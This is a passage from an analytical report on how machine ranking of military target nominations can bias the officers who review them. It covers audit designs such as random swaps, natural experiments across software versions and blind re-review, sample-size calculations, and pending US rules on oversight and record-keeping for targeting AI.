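The method could still help at the cut line. In the example of 400 nominations, the command could review everything that scores above 80 and let the chance of review fall steadily from 100 percent at a score of 80 to zero at 70. On average, this would fill the 100 places, with 80 nominations from above 80 and 20 of the 40 between 70 and 80. Nominations at 75.1 and 74.9 would have almost the same chance of review, so there would be no arbitrary cutoff between them.

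### Voters who mark patterns

Random order can't correct for people who don't judge the items. In ranked-choice elections, voters number the candidates by preference, often by filling in ovals on a grid. In *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, Atsusaka (2024) tested whether some voters simply mark a pattern on the grid, such as a diagonal line that ranks the first name listed first and the last name last.

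Before the 2022 elections, Atsusaka surveyed 258 people in Oakland and 354 in Alaska, showing them the real candidates in random order. Position had little consistent influence on where people ranked particular candidates, and about 91 percent of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. But in the Alaskan races, people often filled in the grid in a pattern. With four candidates, there are 24 ways to fill it in. Random order should make each account for roughly 4 percent of responses, yet the diagonal was far more common.

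The Alaskan respondents also ranked the candidates for each office twice, in separately randomized orders. In the House question 31 percent marked the same pattern both times, and in the Senate question 37 percent did, although no more than 3 percent had seen the same order twice. People with stable preferences should have changed their marks when the names moved. Real voters seem to rank by position less often. Alaska rotates the order by district, and Atsusaka estimates from the districts' results that between 0.6 and 3 percent of Senate ballots came from voters who numbered the names straight down the list. That analysis covers only people who ranked all four candidates.

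Shuffling spreads these votes more evenly, but they still don't reflect voters' judgments of the candidates. Similarly, an officer who accepts every target would approve the same invalid ones in any order.

### Changes to a target queue

A command could keep the machine's priorities for scheduling and still weaken their influence on verdicts. The table shows four ways to do so.

| Change | Effect it addresses | Delay to urgent targets |
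|---|---|---|
| Shuffle nominations within a band or batch | Trust and examination, within the batch | Minutes to hours, depending on its size |
| Hide rank until the officer decides on validity | Trust, and skimming of low-ranked files | None by itself |
| Have two officers work in opposite orders | Trust and examination | Hours for a long batch |
| Review a random sample from below the line | Cutoff | Affects only nominations that lose their place |

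The software could take the next few nominations by machine priority and show them in random order. The next table shows how long the most urgent nomination would wait for its review to begin if one officer spent ten minutes on each nomination.

| Nominations shuffled together | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 44 (one 11-point band) | 3.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
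| 400 (the whole queue) | 33 hours | 67 hours |

Small batches limit the delay, but officers would know that the first batch contained the most important nominations. Adding a few low-ranked files to each batch would make this less obvious but would delay important files further. Even 25 minutes is too long for a missile launcher that is about to move. The command could send such targets straight to review, but officers would then have the least protection from the influence of rank in their most rushed decisions.

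Shuffling also spreads inattention evenly instead of reducing it. If officers can't read every file with equal care, the doubtful files deserve the most attention, and a random order won't reliably put those first. A command might do better to schedule nominations with old imagery or possible civilian use for when officers are fresh, although officers who noticed this would again infer something about a file from its position.

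Hiding the rank takes no extra time, but it works only if the order on the screen doesn't reveal it. The file should still describe what the target does, since the target's military value bears on whether an attack is lawful. If the software has evidence that supports a nomination, it can show that evidence instead of the rank. After the officer has recorded a verdict on validity, the software can show the rank again for planning.

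Having two people review each list in opposite orders doubles the number of reviews. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets a day would take 28 people on 12-hour shifts instead of 14. Approvals would also come later. If both reviewers used the same order, the first of 44 nominations would have both verdicts after ten minutes, but with opposite orders none would have both for almost four hours, and the top one would wait more than seven. CO-OPS gives little reason to expect a benefit that would justify the extra staff and delay, though it tested the method on a list the readers had no reason to trust.

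A random sample is the only one of the four changes that reaches nominations below the cut line. If officers set aside ten of their 100 daily reviews for the 300 nominations below the line, ten nominations just above it lose their places. Any particular nomination below the line, such as the headquarters that the software wrongly scored at 60, has only a one-in-30 chance of being sampled. The sample is mainly useful as a measurement, like the IRS's random audits. After a month, officers would have reviewed 300 low-ranked files. If they judged 80 percent of those targets valid, the true rate would probably be within about five percentage points of that. The command could learn this without attacking any of the sampled targets.

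## Testing approval records for dependence on machine rank

A command that hides ranks or shuffles batches needs to know whether rank affected approvals before the change and whether it still does. An auditor can't determine this from approval rates alone. The auditor also needs fuller records and a comparison in which something other than merit determined a nomination's position.

### What the log has to contain

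| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every nomination on the list, including those nobody opened | Find where officers stopped |
| Rank and score as displayed | Reconstruct what the officer saw, since ranks change when new nominations arrive |
| Software version and the data it used | Work out where another version would have ranked the nomination |
| Time spent on the file | Estimate which files officers examined |
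| Decision, or the lack of one | Tell a rejection from an unread file |
| Reviewer, time of day and length of the queue | Separate rank from strictness, fatigue and workload |
| Later independent judgment of validity, for a sample from every rank | Calculate error rates |

The last record is the hardest to get, because a strike may destroy the evidence and a rejected nomination may never be reviewed again. It also involves two judgments: whether the file justified approval and whether the target was valid. An officer whose maps failed to show that a building had become a school could have approved the target in good faith. A reviewer can assess the officer's judgment by rereading the file, but needs a source outside it to find the error in the map.

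### Why a regression on rank misleads

The obvious analysis, a regression of approval rate on list position, will overstate the effect of rank if the ranking is good, because merit also declines down the list.

The regression can also miss a real effect of rank. Suppose the software ranks by importance, and the most important nominations have the weakest evidence, so that 60 percent are valid at the top and 80 percent at the bottom. Officers who approve every valid nomination, plus half of the invalid ones at the top and none at the bottom, will approve 80 percent at both ends. The regression will show no effect, although a quarter of the approvals at the top are wrong.

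Adding the machine's score to the regression helps if the score captures merit, because the analysis then compares nominations with the same score at different ranks. A single list contains no such nominations, since the software ranks them by score. Within one list, the regression can separate score from rank only by assuming that the relationship between score and approval follows a particular curve, such as a straight line. If the true relationship bends, the bend may appear as an effect of rank.

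The same score can have different ranks on different days. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a nomination that scores 80 is at about rank 81 in a queue of 400 but about rank 21 in a queue of 100. But officers are busier on the day with 400 nominations, so a lower approval rate at rank 81 may be due to haste throughout the list rather than to the rank itself.

The score also leaves out anything the officer can see that the software didn't use, such as a new photograph. If the score measures importance, it may be a poor guide to validity. If officers can see the score, it may influence them just as rank does, and holding it constant would then hide part of the effect the auditor is looking for.

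### Swapping neighbors at random

Randomly swapping neighboring nominations, such as those at ranks 10 and 11, avoids these problems because the nominations shown at the two ranks are then equally good on average, even in ways the score doesn't capture. The higher-priority nomination waits for at most one extra review, so the test is much safer than shuffling the whole queue. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) adds that search engines need such swaps in only a small part of their data.

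An auditor can chain the results to compare distant ranks. If *A*ₖ is the approval rate at rank *k*, then

*A*ₖ / *A*₁ = (*A*₂ / *A*₁) × (*A*₃ / *A*₂) × … × (*A*ₖ / *A*ₖ₋₁)

where each ratio comes from its own swap experiment. Agarwal and colleagues used a chain of this kind as the standard for checking another method on Google Drive's search.

Chaining comparisons between neighboring ranks matters because small differences add up. If each step down the list lowers the approval rate by 1 percent of its value, a nomination with a 90 percent chance of approval at rank 1 would have an 89.1 percent chance at rank 2 and a 67 percent chance at rank 30. An auditor would need about 18,000 decisions at each rank to reliably detect the difference between ranks 1 and 2. The auditor can instead pool all the neighboring pairs, or swap nominations that are further apart and accept a longer delay.

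A swap is meant to change only a nomination's position, but it also changes which file the officer reads just before it. If one verdict influences the next, as seemed to happen among the Bing assessors, the swap measures that influence as well as the effect of position. Chaining also assumes that a step down the list reduces every nomination's chance of approval by the same proportion. A trust effect that mainly helps invalid targets would violate that assumption.

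### Nominations that different software versions rank differently

Random swaps require the command's cooperation, but past records may already contain a similar experiment. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that search companies often run several ranking programs at once. One program may rank a result third and another eighth. If the company assigns searches to programs at random, it also randomizes which of those positions the result appears in.

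Suppose a command assigns 60 percent of its queues at random to version A of its software and the rest to version B. An auditor finds 1,000 nominations that A would place at rank 5 and B at rank 20. Of the 600 that A handled, officers approved 480, or 80 percent. Of the 400 that B handled, they approved 280, or 70 percent. Because the queues were assigned at random, the two groups are equally good on average, so the ten-point gap comes from rank.

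The auditor has to know where the other version would have placed each nomination, so the command must keep the old software and its input data. No nomination has to appear twice. Comparing everything at rank 5 under version A with everything at rank 20 under version B would bring back the original confounding.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on arXiv's search engine, using three rankers and about 53,000 queries. They used half the queries for a swap experiment, for comparison. The estimates from natural variation mostly fell within the swap experiment's 95 percent confidence interval. They were also more precise, because about 93 percent of documents changed rank between rankers and so supplied useful data.

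On Google Drive, the two rankers gave identical top-five lists for about three quarters of queries. With 877,689 queries, the method still came close to the results of random swaps. Raw click rates were the furthest off of the methods compared, which suggests that approval rates by rank are a poor measure of bias.

The method fails if different versions handle different kinds of nomination. A military command would probably replace one version with the next instead of running both, and the war may change in the meantime. If version A ranked fixed targets in the first week and version B ranked moving vehicles in the fourth, the difference in approvals would reflect the targets as well as their ranks. A change of language model in Maven would help an auditor only if the old and new models had run side by side, or if little else had changed.

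Agarwal and colleagues also assume that the chance of examination depends on rank alone. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) relaxes this assumption by letting the chance vary with context as well. An officer might read every file about a command post but only the top few about trucks, and an average over both would not describe how the officer reads either kind. If officers also trust high ranks, the comparison still measures the total effect of rank on those nominations, but the auditor can no longer attribute that effect to examination alone.

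### Just above and just below a line

If only one version of the software has run, an auditor can look for places where a tiny difference in score greatly changes where a nomination appears. The last nomination on the first screen may be almost identical to the first one on the second screen, but officers have to turn the page to see the second screen. Comparing cases on either side of a threshold like this is called a regression discontinuity design.

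An auction determines the order of ads on search pages, so an ad in a high position may differ from lower ones in many ways. *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators* (Narayanan and Kalyanam, 2015) therefore compares ads that barely won a position with ads that barely lost it, which should be similar. *Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising*, a patent application, lists the steps: choosing how close the scores must be, keeping only the observations within that range, adjusting for fixed differences (such as those between advertisers), and estimating the jump in clicks at the threshold.

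The textbook chapter *Advertising Response Measurement* describes the position effects as smaller than simple comparisons had suggested. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that moving an ad from position seven to six increased clicks by 19.5 percent, while moving it from eight to seven made no difference. Position mattered little when consumers already knew the brand well. A test at one page break therefore can't measure position effects elsewhere in the list.

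The effect an auditor measures in a target queue depends on where in the ranking the auditor looks for a jump in approvals. Officers give verdicts on both sides of a page break, so a jump there would suggest an examination or trust effect. A jump at the point where review stops mostly reflects the cutoff itself, because nominations below it have no verdicts to compare.

The design assumes that nobody can push particular nominations over the line. A unit that knows where the line is might raise a favored target's score from 74 to 76, much as physicists time their submissions to arXiv. The auditor should check whether unusually many nominations score just above the line and unusually few just below it. The comparison also fails if something else changes at the line, for example if a senior officer reviews everything on the first page.

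### A second review without the rank

An auditor can use blind re-review even when the records don't happen to contain a natural experiment. The auditor draws a sample from every part of the list, including rejected and unopened nominations, and gives the files to reviewers who can't see the rank, the score or the first verdict. The reviewers should see only the evidence that was available at the time, not later photographs of bomb damage.

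Suppose the original officers approved 90 percent of the sampled nominations near the top of the list and 70 percent near the bottom, while blind reviewers approved 75 and 65 percent of the same files. The officers' approval rate was 15 points higher than the reviewers' at the top and 5 points higher at the bottom. If the blind reviewers are 5 points stricter everywhere, the remaining 10 points at the top are associated with high rank.

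This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than a random swap, because the files at the top still differ from those at the bottom in more than rank. If the blind reviewers are stricter only about blurred images, and most of the blurred images are near the top, the comparison will show a rank effect that doesn't exist. Reviewers may also guess the rank from the file. Two people who rely on the same outdated map can agree on the same invalid target, so part of the sample needs checking against independent sources.

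A training exercise could test the trust effect more directly. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, randomly labeled as coming from a person or an AI. A command could give officers identical target files, randomly labeled rank 3 or rank 300. If everyone had to spend the same time reading the file, a difference in verdicts would point to trust. Officers may behave differently when no strike will follow, but nobody should put false ranks in a live queue.

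### How many decisions an audit needs

Small audits can easily miss a serious effect. To tell an approval rate of *p*₁ from one of *p*₂, the number of decisions needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80 percent. For rates of 90 and 85 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 decisions per group.

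The formula treats every decision as independent, but verdicts by the same officer on the same day tend to resemble each other. If an audit compares whole days or whole reviewers, the number has to rise by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of decisions in each cluster and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical. With 40 decisions per officer per day and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 2.95.

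| Approval rates compared | Decisions per group, independent | Decisions per group, clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 580 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 2,000 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 | 11,300 |
| 90% and 89% | 14,700 | 43,500 |

Swaps within each officer's queue largely avoid this penalty, because the same officer on the same day contributes to both groups. They also use reviews that officers would do anyway. At 100 reviews a day, a swap experiment could collect 1,360 decisions in two weeks if every review belonged to one of the two groups. Blind re-review of the same number of files, at ten minutes each, would take 19 extra 12-hour shifts.

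A discontinuity design is slower because it discards most of the data. In a daily queue of 400 with four nominations per score point, only eight nominations on each side are within two points of the cutoff, so collecting 680 on each side takes 85 days. Widening the range to five points cuts this to 34 days, but the nominations then differ more in merit, and the auditor has to adjust for the difference.

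### Splitting concentration among its causes

A simple measure of concentration is the share of approvals that comes from the top quarter of the list. If approvals were spread evenly, it would be 25 percent. The share can reach 100 percent without any biased verdicts, as it did when officers had time to review only 100 of 400 nominations, so the auditor has to work out what caused a high share.

Suppose we estimate from a blind review of a sample that the four quarters of a 400-item queue contain 70, 60, 60 and 50 valid targets. The log shows that officers reached all of the first two quarters, half of the third and none of the fourth. They examined 90, 80 and 60 percent of the files they reached in the first three quarters and left the others undecided. They approved every valid target they examined, as well as a fifth of the invalid ones in the first quarter. The table adds these factors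 one at a time.

| Approvals expected from | 1st quarter | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Top quarter's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit alone | 70 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 29% |
| Merit and cutoff | 70 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 44% |
| Merit, cutoff and examination | 63 | 48 | 18 | 0 | 49% |
| All of these and trust | 68 | 48 | 18 | 0 | 51% |

Of the 26 points above an even spread, merit accounts for 4, the cutoff for 15, examination for 5 and trust for 2. The split depends somewhat on the order in which these factors are added. Adding the cutoff last would require a guess about how closely officers would have read the fourth quarter, which they never reached. If they would have examined 60 percent of it, the cutoff would account for 13 points and examination for 7.

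Examination and trust are also hard to tell apart, because an auditor who counts every opened file as examined will attribute some careless approvals to misplaced trust.

A cause can add little to the concentration and still do much of the harm. In this example, trust adds only two points but produces all of the roughly five approvals of invalid targets. The cutoff adds far more and produces no such approvals, though it leaves many valid targets without a verdict. An auditor who reported only the top quarter's share would draw attention away from the approvals of invalid targets.

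### Reading a flat approval rate

Officers who judge nominations in quite different ways can all produce equal approval rates at every rank, so equal rates are less reassuring than they look. Each row below compares 100 nominations at the top of a list with 100 at the bottom.

| Officer | Valid (top / bottom) | Approved (top / bottom) | Invalid but approved (top / bottom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every file correctly | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 0 / 0 |
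| Approves everything | 80 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 20 / 20 |
| Trusts high ranks, on a list with weaker cases at the top | 70 / 80 | 80 / 80 | 10 / 0 |

Only the last column distinguishes them, so for each part of the list an audit has to report both the share of invalid targets that officers approved and the share of valid targets that they rejected.

Comparing error rates takes larger samples than comparing approval rates, because only some nominations are invalid. To tell whether officers approve 25 percent of invalid targets at the top of the queue and 10 percent at the bottom, an auditor needs about 97 invalid nominations in each group. If one nomination in five is invalid, the auditor has to check about 485 nominations per group.

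Agreement with the machine cannot replace these figures. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) mathematically analyzes joint decisions by a person and an algorithm, such as a doctor and a program classifying a scan. Together they can do better than either alone, but if the person is anchored on the algorithm's order, the combination always performs worse. An officer who follows the ranking closely would often agree with it but add little.

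### Audits of judges and environmental inspectors

Published audits of decisions made with algorithmic help come mainly from civilian government. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examined American bail decisions, where judges can override an algorithm's recommendation. It found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

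The study had only partial data on outcomes, since a court can't observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Target records have a similar gap. The result also shows that a high rejection rate doesn't prove good judgment, because officers who often overrule the machine may do it badly. An average over all officers would hide the few who overrule it well.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment inside Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Analysts were randomly assigned to receive case lists from either managers or an algorithm, and the suggested completion date for each case was randomized separately. The algorithm's lists reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points, while suggested dates increased it by about 4.

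That experiment measured timeliness rather than whether the analysts decided correctly, and it didn't vary a case's position in its list. But it shows that a working enforcement agency can randomize case lists and signals of priority, as English hospitals did with mammograms and X-rays. No published audit appears to have tested a military target queue this way.

### What US rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Software that only recommends targets largely falls outside it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to AI that supports or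 influences decisions about using force, including target development, or write new guidelines for it. Small Wars Journal reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI.

A 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI encourages real-time monitoring, but it isn't binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials for three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten positions.

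Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act requires a team to develop mandatory rules for assessing and overseeing the Pentagon's AI models. The advocacy group ARI, which supported the provision, says the rules cover how the Pentagon evaluates models and approves their uses. A model could pass such an assessment even if officers gave its top-ranked targets too little scrutiny.

Two Senate bills come closer to what an auditor needs. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced by Mark Kelly, would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions. Adam Schiff's HALO Act has a similar requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Both bills describe the records as a basis for review after an engagement. If commands kept records only for targets they attacked, an auditor would have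 no rejected or unread nominations to compare with the attacked ones.

Kelly's bill would also create a repository of incidents, including cases where AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement but forces never attacked it. This would record some of the errors that officers caught. It would omit errors that nobody noticed, and it wouldn't show how many nominations officers had reviewed at each machine rank.

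A House bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, with an exemption for missile defense, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If commands recorded the results, they would have an independent check on each file. But a checker who knew that a target ranked first might accept weaker confirmation, so checkers should not know the rank.

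Sen. Kelly added a provision on human responsibility to the Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). In mid-November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The Pentagon already requires some of this record-keeping for software. Since September 8, 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An auditor of target approvals would need the same information, along with the officers' decisions. Commands may keep such logs under classified rules, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

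Even good records need someone to analyze them. At a congressional hearing in September, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) also describes a May inspector general's review that found the Pentagon had stopped funding a data platform for tracking civilian harm. Reports of civilian harm are one of the few sources independent of the target file that could show an approval was wrong.
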